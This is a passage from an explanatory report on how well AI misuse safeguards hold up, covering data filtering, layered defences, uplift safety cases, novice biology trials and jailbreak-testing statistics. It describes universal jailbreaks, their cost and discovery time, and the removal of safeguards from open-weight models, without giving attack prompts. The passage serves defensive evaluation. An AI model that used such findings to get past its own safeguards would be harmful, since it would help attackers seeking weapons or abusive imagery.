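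Filtering hazardous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. Casper describes a proof of concept in which researchers removed a large amount of biohazard-related text before training. The resulting model was about ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by earlier post-training methods, probably because fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's tendency to refuse but takes longer to teach it knowledge it never had. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

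Even so, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples could be a bigger obstacle, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how big. It might be considerable for weapons, since people who already have good technical material need the model's help less.

Filtering has also had mixed results. It did little when researchers tried a version of it on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, find that it works best on a whole field of knowledge. It works poorly on niche topics and on simple tendencies such as rudeness.

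A filtered model can also use information it never learned in training. In one experiment, a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answer. This is a serious limitation now that models can search the web. A model that knows nothing about a field might be bad at finding and judging sources, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large models.

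### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the same idea to cyberattacks by removing hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. It wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

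The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The safer version is therefore still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

One reason may be that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning the company trained an existing model further. Leaving hacking material out of that later training doesn't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

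Hacking skill is also hard to separate from ordinary programming skill, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Casper and colleagues had left open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Moonshot's result suggests that a developer can reduce such abilities somewhat but would have to give up much more to reduce them a lot.

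Moonshot reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. On this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro gives attackers little they could not already download. That is a reasonable defence of the release if a rival's model is a fair baseline. The 81% figure also applies to the model as released, before anyone else has retrained it.

### Casual users and persistent attackers

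The same set of safeguards can work well against casual users of nudification tools and badly against a persistent attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time on Vicuna without any added safeguard, while the adapted attacks succeeded 74% of the time. One of the probes blocked 89 of 100 plain requests and none of the adapted ones. A curious teenager is likely to type a plain request and may give up when it fails.

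Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attempts come from casual users and 100 from persistent ones. Each of two layers lets through 1% of the casual attempts and 91% of the persistent ones, so each leaks 10% overall. About 83 attempts will get past both layers, nearly all from persistent users, even if the layers fail independently within each group. Multiplying the two overall rates would predict only 10. Together, the layers still stop more than 90% of all attempts, which would be a good result for deepfakes. If everyone who attempts mass murder is persistent, however, the layers let through 83% of attempts at catastrophic misuse.

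Each extra layer also adds some delay, even if the layer is easy to overcome. An extra hour of work will put off many people who wanted a fake nude as a joke, but it is unlikely to stop someone who has spent a year planning an attack.

Persistence varies among people who seek deepfakes and among those who seek weapons. A stalker may be very persistent, and many of the people behind past biological plots were amateurs who might have given up on a model that kept refusing. Stopping such amateurs also lowers the risk of catastrophe, though probably by less than their share of attackers, because those who remain are likely to be more capable.

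The advantage of layered safeguards against casual users also depends on nobody else doing the difficult part for those users. Nudification websites already do it by selling finished images to people who could not have got past a mainstream model's filters. Someone who shares a retrained open-weight model can do much the same for would-be hackers or weapon makers.

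## From a bypassed safeguard to a catastrophe

A fake nude does harm as soon as someone gets past the safeguard and generates it, but weapons advice leads to catastrophe only if someone uses it to carry out an attack. In the example of 20 would-be mass killers, the 88% chance of catastrophe at 10% leakage holds only if every leak leads to a successful attack. The true figure depends on what an attacker still has to do after getting an answer, and on how much of that work the model can help with.

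### What an attacker still has to do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the route to a chemical or biological catastrophe as a long series of tasks that require knowledge and skill and often fail, with many bottlenecks. An attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it, while avoiding injury and arrest throughout. Failure at any step can end the project. An attacker with a 40% chance of success at each of five steps would complete all five about 1% of the time (0.4^5 ≈ 0.01).

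For the 20 attackers, the share of leaks that end in catastrophe changes both the risk and the leakage that a developer can afford:

| Share of leaks that end in catastrophe | Chance of at least one catastrophe at 10% leakage | Leakage that keeps this chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |

Refusal training and a filter that together leak 2% would be good enough for a 1% ceiling if the true share is 1%, but would leak 40 times too much if it is 100%. This share therefore matters more than most improvements to a filter, and nobody knows it with any confidence.

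The table also counts attacks as caused by the model even if they would have succeeded without it. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much it adds to the risk, which takes a more detailed calculation.

### Counting the time that safeguards cost

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such a calculation for a hosted AI assistant. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.) They assume that a persistent attacker will eventually get answers, and ask how long this takes and whether the attacker will still be trying by then, rather than what share of attempts gets past the safeguards.

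Their model has these inputs:

- a is the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt means that a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
- D is the expected damage from one success.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that attackers will invest before giving up.
- p_none(t) is the chance of success after time t without the assistant.
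- p_pre(t) is the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- Q is the number of harmful requests per day that an attacker would make to that unprotected assistant.
- E(r) is the total time an attacker loses to evading safeguards while getting r requests answered.

Experts on the threat estimate most of these, with help from tests of what the model can do. Testers who attack the safeguards measure E(r). The yearly risk without the assistant, and the risk with the safeguarded assistant, are:

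R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The first equation as published has p_pre, but by the definitions it should have p_none. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who give up at different times. The difference, R_post − R_none, is the risk the assistant adds. Clymer and colleagues call this difference "uplift", although it measures expected damage and not just a higher chance of success.

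The remaining unknown is p_post(t), the chance of success with the safeguards in place, which comes from:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards. Safeguards add E(r) days to the time needed to get equally far, which shifts the curve of success over time to the right.

As an invented example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, a success kills 10,000 people, and every attacker gives up after six months. The chance of success after six months is 0.1% without the assistant and 1% with an unprotected one. After three months with an unprotected assistant, it is 0.3%. If evading the safeguards takes three of the six months, attackers get only as far as they would in three months with an unprotected assistant, so their chance is also 0.3%. Expected deaths are 200 a year with no assistant, 2,000 with an unprotected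 one and 600 with a safeguarded one. The safeguards therefore reduce the expected deaths added by the assistant from 1,800 to 400 a year.

If evasion took five of the six months, an attacker might do better working from books without the assistant. In the last equation, p_post would then fall below p_none, but a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so the added risk should be zero, not negative. A model may therefore add no risk even if everyone can eventually defeat its safeguard, provided that defeating it takes more time than the model saves, although counting leaks alone would make that safeguard look worthless.

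The calculation is less reassuring about patient attackers. Losing three months matters much more to someone who gives up after six months than to someone who will keep going for two years. The people most likely to succeed are therefore the ones delay affects least, and an estimate of f(t) based on typical amateurs would miss them.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose each one to err on the side of caution. One assumption is that releasing the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts. If the release encouraged 20 more people a year to try, expected deaths in the example would be 1,200 a year, and the added deaths would be 1,000 instead of 400.

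### A sudden collapse of the safeguards

Safeguards that pass a test before release can fail afterwards, because far more people then look for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Simulated attackers start their projects at different times, so some are already partway through when the jailbreak appears. The yearly risk rises and then levels off at a higher value.

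With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because attackers still needed months of work. Clymer and colleagues base a response rule on this delay. The developer keeps testing the safeguards after release. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model. This is shorter than the delay, so the risk stays below the limit even if the safeguards fail completely.

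A month would be far too slow for nudification, given that Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. Making a weapon takes long enough to give the developer time that it would not have with a deepfake.

But the month starts only when the developer notices the problem. In the simulated case, that leaves about two months to discover the jailbreak, which might not be enough if a small group keeps it private. Cutting off access also doesn't erase the answers attackers have already saved. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone to begin an attempt, which seems optimistic.

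Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious guesses at every step would protect against error, but they could also produce so many false alarms that developers burden users unnecessarily. The figures of three months and one month are only illustrations. The method also works poorly for some dangers. If a handful of answers is enough to cause harm, or harm follows within days, no repair would come in time, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. If there are many routes to the same harm, testers may not think of them all.

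### From one answer to a model without safeguards

Leaks also differ in how much they help and how many people they help. Mediocre advice on every step of an attack can be more dangerous than an excellent answer about one step. If an attacker must succeed at five steps and has a 20% chance at each, the overall chance is about 0.03%. An answer that made one step certain would raise the overall chance fivefold, to 0.16%. Help that doubled the chance at every step would raise it 32-fold, to about 1%.

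When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It was therefore most worried about universal jailbreaks. An attacker who needed 60 answers, and spent two days of trial and error on each, would take four months to evade the safeguards. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak in two weeks would need only those two weeks, and someone who copied it from a website might need an hour.

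Anthropic noted in 2026 that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed one, mainly for cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), the proposed scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. Ease of discovery matters because a broad jailbreak that one researcher finds and reports does much less damage than the same jailbreak posted on a public forum.

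All 20 attackers can also use the same published jailbreak. If there is a 10% chance that someone publishes one, and each attacker who uses it has a 1% chance of success, the overall chance of a catastrophe is a little under 2%. But once the jailbreak is public, the chance rises to 18% and stays there until the developer repairs the model.

With an open-weight model, someone will almost certainly remove the safeguards, as people already have on thousands of such models. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, E(r) then falls to roughly zero for everybody and p_post becomes p_pre. The developer can't apply the one-month rule because it can't restrict access to the model, so the 18% chance of a catastrophe applies from the start and no repair can lower it. The chance would stay within 1% only if each of the 20 attackers had at most a 0.05% chance of success with the model's full help.

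A single answer can be harmful because it might give an expert the one missing fact they need. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, distinguishes lone attackers, who gain information but still lack expertise, from organised groups, which can pool their skills and turn the same information into a working operation. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already so capable, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

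### A laboratory trial with novices

The danger from a universal jailbreak or an altered open-weight model depends on how much an unprotected model helps its user. Test results suggest that it helps a lot. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice still has to understand the advice and carry it out by hand.

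*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest trial of its kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use the internet and leading chatbots, and 76 could use only the internet. The chatbots ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included wrong ones. The assessors didn't know who had used a chatbot.

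Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the ratio of the two rates could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62. In growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 68.8% succeeded with a chatbot and 55.3% without. That difference was not quite statistically significant, but the people with chatbots succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked.

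Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains can compound over a long project. If each of five independent steps became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become almost six times as likely to succeed. But the steps are probably not independent, since people who are good at one tend to be good at others. In the same model, chatbots made completing all three core tasks only 1.32 times as likely.

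The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect from the chatbots of mid-2025, at least for novices and tasks like these, but poor evidence that there was no effect. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to carry out the process from start to finish. An attacker would have to do all of that in secret, but could take longer than eight weeks.

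Experts had expected the novices to do better and the chatbots to help them much more. In a survey before the results, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on this barrier, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, because experts had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

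Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing DNA fragments and a method for joining them, which people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly because the right fragments were among those they requested. In their last attempts, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 people completed the task. The success rate among those who began with a workable plan was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count.

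Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that chatbots from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better than the older ones did. The trial's results are probably too low for current models, though only a new trial could show by how much.

### Trials on paper and on screen

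Trials without laboratory work are quicker and can be larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Most participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group planned without a chatbot and then revised its plans with one, a second never had a chatbot, and a third had one from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used a chatbot. The model was unreleased, and most of the researchers worked at Amazon.

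Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological scenario, not in the biological one. They counted uplift as material if it was a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of a scoring scale, both in writing new plans and in revising old ones. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the limits.

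For catastrophic misuse, this definition could miss important effects. One of the scales was the estimated probability, from 0% to 100%, that a plan would cause mass casualties. An increase from 2% to 8% on that scale would quadruple the estimated risk but not count as material, because it is less than ten percentage points.

The experts' estimates also offer a rough check on the assumption that 1% of leaks end in catastrophe. For plans written or revised with the model, their lowest average estimate of the chance of causing mass casualties was 2.6% in the biological scenario, 11% in the chemical one and 21% in the radiological one. With 20 attempts and 10% leakage, these would imply chances of at least one success of about 5%, 20% and 35%. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and these figures are probably too high, given how badly experts overestimated novices in the laboratory trial. "Mass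 casualties" means at least 100, so the estimates include attacks much smaller than the worst ones.

Computer-based tests show the largest effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts without chatbots on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The study had 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tests.

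The 4.16 from these tests is a ratio of correct answers, while the 1.42 from the laboratory is a ratio of completed tasks, so the two do not contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such numbers directly. Clymer and colleagues' model requires a ratio of successful attacks, which neither number measures.

### Help for people with training

These trials studied novices, but some of the people worth worrying about are scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. Someone who already has a laboratory and practical skills has completed several of the hardest steps toward a weapon.

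There is less evidence on experts. Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to develop scenarios using a version with its safeguards removed, and to score its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which denotes a model that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The model made large numerical errors and overstated what its designs could do, and users who knew enough to challenge it were more likely to catch these problems.

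Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known weapons, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It judged the risk of catastrophe with its safeguards to be "low, but still not negligible". MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the judgment about new weapons, objected that this judgment may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. With so few people, one more opinion like the third chemist's, or one strongly in the other direction, could change the overall result. The scores also have no comparison group, so they can't show how the same experts would have done without the model.

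### As models do more of the work

In the computer-based tests, models working alone often did better than novices using them, because the novices either failed to draw out what the models could do or spoiled good answers. The user's inexperience matters less when a model can carry out a long task by itself, because the user no longer has to know which questions to ask. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two automated tests of planning a complicated virology project from start to finish. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

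Automation removes steps at which an attacker could fail. An attacker with a 40% chance of success at each of five steps completes all five about 1% of the time. If a model does two of the steps almost perfectly, the chance of completing all five rises to about 6.4%. If there are 20 attempts and each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe then rises from 2% to 12%, although the safeguards leak no more than before. If only one step remained for the attacker, that chance would be 56%.

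The physical steps in a biological attack are the hardest to automate, so the chain from a bypassed safeguard to a biological catastrophe may stay long for some time. Laboratory robots and better tools for guiding novices could shorten it, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not cover either. Cyberattacks have fewer such obstacles because many consist almost entirely of computer work, which a capable AI agent could do from beginning to end.

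Stronger models also leave less time for repairs. The three-month delay in Clymer and colleagues' simulation came from the months of work that attackers still had to do. If a stronger model cut that work to a few weeks, a developer that took a month to respond would be too late. The developer would have to recalculate the delay for each more capable model, and either respond faster or release the model only with safeguards much less likely to collapse.

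## What tests of safeguards can and cannot show

To find out how likely a model's safeguards are to collapse, a developer must have people attack them before release. The testers send harmful requests and record which ones get through. They can report the results in several ways, and a model that looks excellent by one measure can look poor by another.

### Averages, universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one

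The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that obtain the harmful output. It depends as much on the attacks as on the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports three biology tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's standard test of severe requests, the model responded safely 94% of the time. In a test by the organisation SecureBio, which used its own set of requests, the model refused 66% of those it should have refused, even with its additional safeguards on. On prompts that OpenAI had designed to defeat its earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10%. Attack success rates from different companies therefore can't be compared unless their models were tested with the same attacks.

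An average can also hide a weakness. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the paper concludes that overall figures understate what still gets through.

Whether this matters depends on who is attacking. Suppose that one of 1,000 possible attack methods always works and the others never do, so the average success rate is 0.1%. If a million casual users of an image editor each try one method at random, the editor will produce about 1,000 abusive images and refuse the rest. The average is enough to predict that total, and by the harm-reduction standard the safeguard is very good. But 20 would-be mass killers facing the same safeguard on a language model can keep trying, or copy the working method from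 whoever finds it first, so all 20 may get through. For a zero-tolerance standard, the relevant figure is the success rate of the best method a determined attacker can find, which here is 100%.

(The average can mislead about deepfakes too. If the working method spreads on a forum, casual users will stop choosing at random.)

Testers who want to know the worst case look for a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies leads the group at the AI Security Institute that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the group has worked with most of the leading developers to look for universal jailbreaks. By the end of 2025, the institute had found one in every system it had tested.

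A rule that no universal jailbreak may exist would therefore have failed all of those systems, including the best defended. It also couldn't distinguish a model that a beginner breaks in ten minutes from one that takes an expert several days. Measuring the time or money needed to find a jailbreak makes that distinction, and it suits the calculation by Clymer and colleagues, in which safeguards work by taking up attackers' time. Its weakness is that the first attacker spends most of that time or money, since others can copy a published method.

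### Clean results and the 3/n rule

When testers find no failures at all, that is weaker evidence than it looks. If the attempts are independent, the highest leakage q still reasonably compatible with n clean attempts is the one at which all n would fail 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence that leakage is no higher than about 3/n. In the example of 20 attackers who each try once, this leaves the following risk:

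| Clean attempts in the test | Highest leakage still plausible | Chance that at least one of 20 attackers gets through at that leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

A developer that wants to show that leakage is no higher than 0.05% therefore needs about 6,000 attempts, all of which fail. If one attempt succeeds, it needs about 9,500 in total. The harm-reduction standard is much easier to test. With a thousand attempts, a developer can measure a leakage of 10% to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether a new filter has halved it.

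Automated systems can easily make 6,000 attempts, but grading the answers correctly is harder. If graders miss a random third of the harmful answers, 6,000 attempts with no harmful answers found show only that leakage is below about 0.075%. The developer would need 9,000 such attempts to show that it is below about 0.05%.

Chatbots also give varying answers to the same prompt, so a refusal the first time doesn't guarantee a refusal the tenth time. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models about 90 safety prompts, repeating each one many times. Models with similar scores on a conventional test, which took three answers per prompt, could have quite different failure rates when they answered each prompt more often. These rates overstate the danger because they count gibberish as well as harmful answers as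 failures. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may not be independent, in which case the results are less certain than the statistics imply.

The most serious problem with the 3/n rule is that it assumes the test attempts are a fair sample of what attackers will do. If a weakness shows up in one random attempt in 100,000, a test of 6,000 such attempts would miss it 94% of the time. But attackers build on whatever comes closest to working, and once they find the weakness they can use it every time. The rule therefore puts an upper limit on the estimated success rate only for attempts like those in the test.

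### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Even without clever attackers, a test covers far fewer requests than a popular model handles. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at large scale from a test that might not produce any.

Jones and colleagues estimate each request's chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. This gives more information than an ordinary test, which records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. An ordinary test treats two failed requests the same, even if one had a 1% chance of success and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance. For one particular harmful text, Jones and colleagues can calculate the chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. To estimate the chance of any useful harmful answer, they have to sample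 the model's responses to each request a hundred times or more.

They then look at the ten most dangerous requests in the test and project how much more dangerous the worst request would be in a larger set. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, they assume that for large n:

−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

The test results determine the constants c and k. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods.

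As an invented example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-billion chance (10^−9) of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time the requests become ten times rarer, it will be 4 for one request in 10,000 and about 2.7 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have roughly a one-in-460 chance of producing a harmful answer, although no request in the test had a chance near that high.

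Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that counted any answer with useful instructions, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

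These are good results for a difficult problem, but a tenfold error matters a great deal under a low ceiling. If a developer forecasts leakage of 0.05% and the actual rate is 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 20 attackers gets through is about 10% instead of 1%.

The method applies less widely than its accuracy suggests. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so they did not test it on users who adapt their requests to the model's answers. They checked forecasts only for sets of requests up to a thousand times the size of the test set, because checking billions of requests would have cost too much. The method should therefore work best for misuse by many casual users who send similar requests. That describes most nudification better than it describes an attempt at mass murder, although they developed the method with catastrophic misuse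 in mind.

They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is dangerous. If each of 10,000 requests has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A developer that finds and blocks the worst prompts may not reduce that risk by much.

### Very high reliability and the five steps

Engineers of safety-critical software recognized the limits of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems, such as some in airliners, that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. Running several versions of the program together doesn't remove the difficulty, because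 engineers would then have to measure how often the versions fail at the same time, and measuring such a rare event takes just as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a clean record should give. If nothing else is known about a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another 1,000. They found that other evidence, such as good development methods and experience with similar products, helps but cannot make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude.

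A leakage rate of 0.05% is a modest target by these standards. The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to confirm, because nobody can stage catastrophes as tests. If the only evidence were the absence of a catastrophe, a developer would need about 300 years without one to show that a model's yearly chance of causing one was below 1%, and it would have replaced the model hundreds of times by then.

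Developers therefore have to combine test results with other evidence in an explicit argument. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out how to do this in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards that the released system will have.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, including from attacks on the whole set and on individual safeguards.
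4. Plan regular reassessments after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

The AI Security Institute wants outsiders to produce some of the evidence or review it. It also suggests publishing the final justification, with sensitive details removed. These steps would make it harder for a developer to choose a flattering test and report only the score.

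Under the five steps, the developer decides how much leakage to accept, so a company could follow them all and accept 10% leakage for biological weapons. The principles also omit measures against theft of the model, and a limit on the chance of catastrophe has to account for theft.

### How long experts take

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives figures for how long its experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak:

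| What the experts compared | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended hosted one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

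In the first comparison, a publicly known method got past the older model's safeguards, while the newer model's safeguards required a new and complicated method. Each method worked on about 90% of requests or more. The institute attributes differences in how hard models are to attack mainly to how much work a company has put into its defences. It found almost no connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so developers cannot expect more capable models to be safer without extra work.

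The figures show real progress against biological misuse. Even so, seven hours is not long for someone planning to spend months on a weapon.

A real attacker could take much longer than the institute's experts. The institute expects a novice to need far more time, and its testers get help that outsiders don't. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company let them read its internal policies and the private reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned off some safeguards so they could examine others separately. But the testers have limited time, while attackers can wait for somebody to publish a method. The hours testers need are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how long a safeguard will hold.

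The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's group needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

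OpenAI had also spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The length of a search cannot show how many weaknesses are left, and in this case human experts found more. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that four private testing firms had found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to open up forbidden uses without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which the company says it addressed. It thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind.

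### FAR.AI's price comparison

Companies and governments test different models in different ways, so their results are rarely directly comparable. In July 2026, the testing organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four hosted models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

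The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports results for 1,000 attacks that FAR.AI assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that an experienced tester put together:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
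| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the two models that withstood the attacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using this approach would probably have to spend more than $14,000, a statistical lower limit, to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

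A single price for a model can also mislead. The cheapest area for Grok 4.5 was cyber, at $24. In biology, expert attackers found no universal jailbreak for the model, though they had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The headline figure of $58 is therefore a poor measure of biological misuse, the danger that most worries advocates of a strict ceiling.

The zeros for biology are uncertain too. In a check against human judgements, FAR.AI's automated graders missed 33% of successful biological answers. If they missed a third of the answers to every attack, an attack that worked on all the biological requests would score about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses must have been less evenly spread than that, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did qualify. But a zero is still weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11%. FAR.AI also didn't check whether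 the answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a model to have safeguards up to date enough that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds reliably gets it to help with these threats. Developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that their competitors already use, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could feasibly have added. FAR.AI stresses that passing does not guarantee safety.

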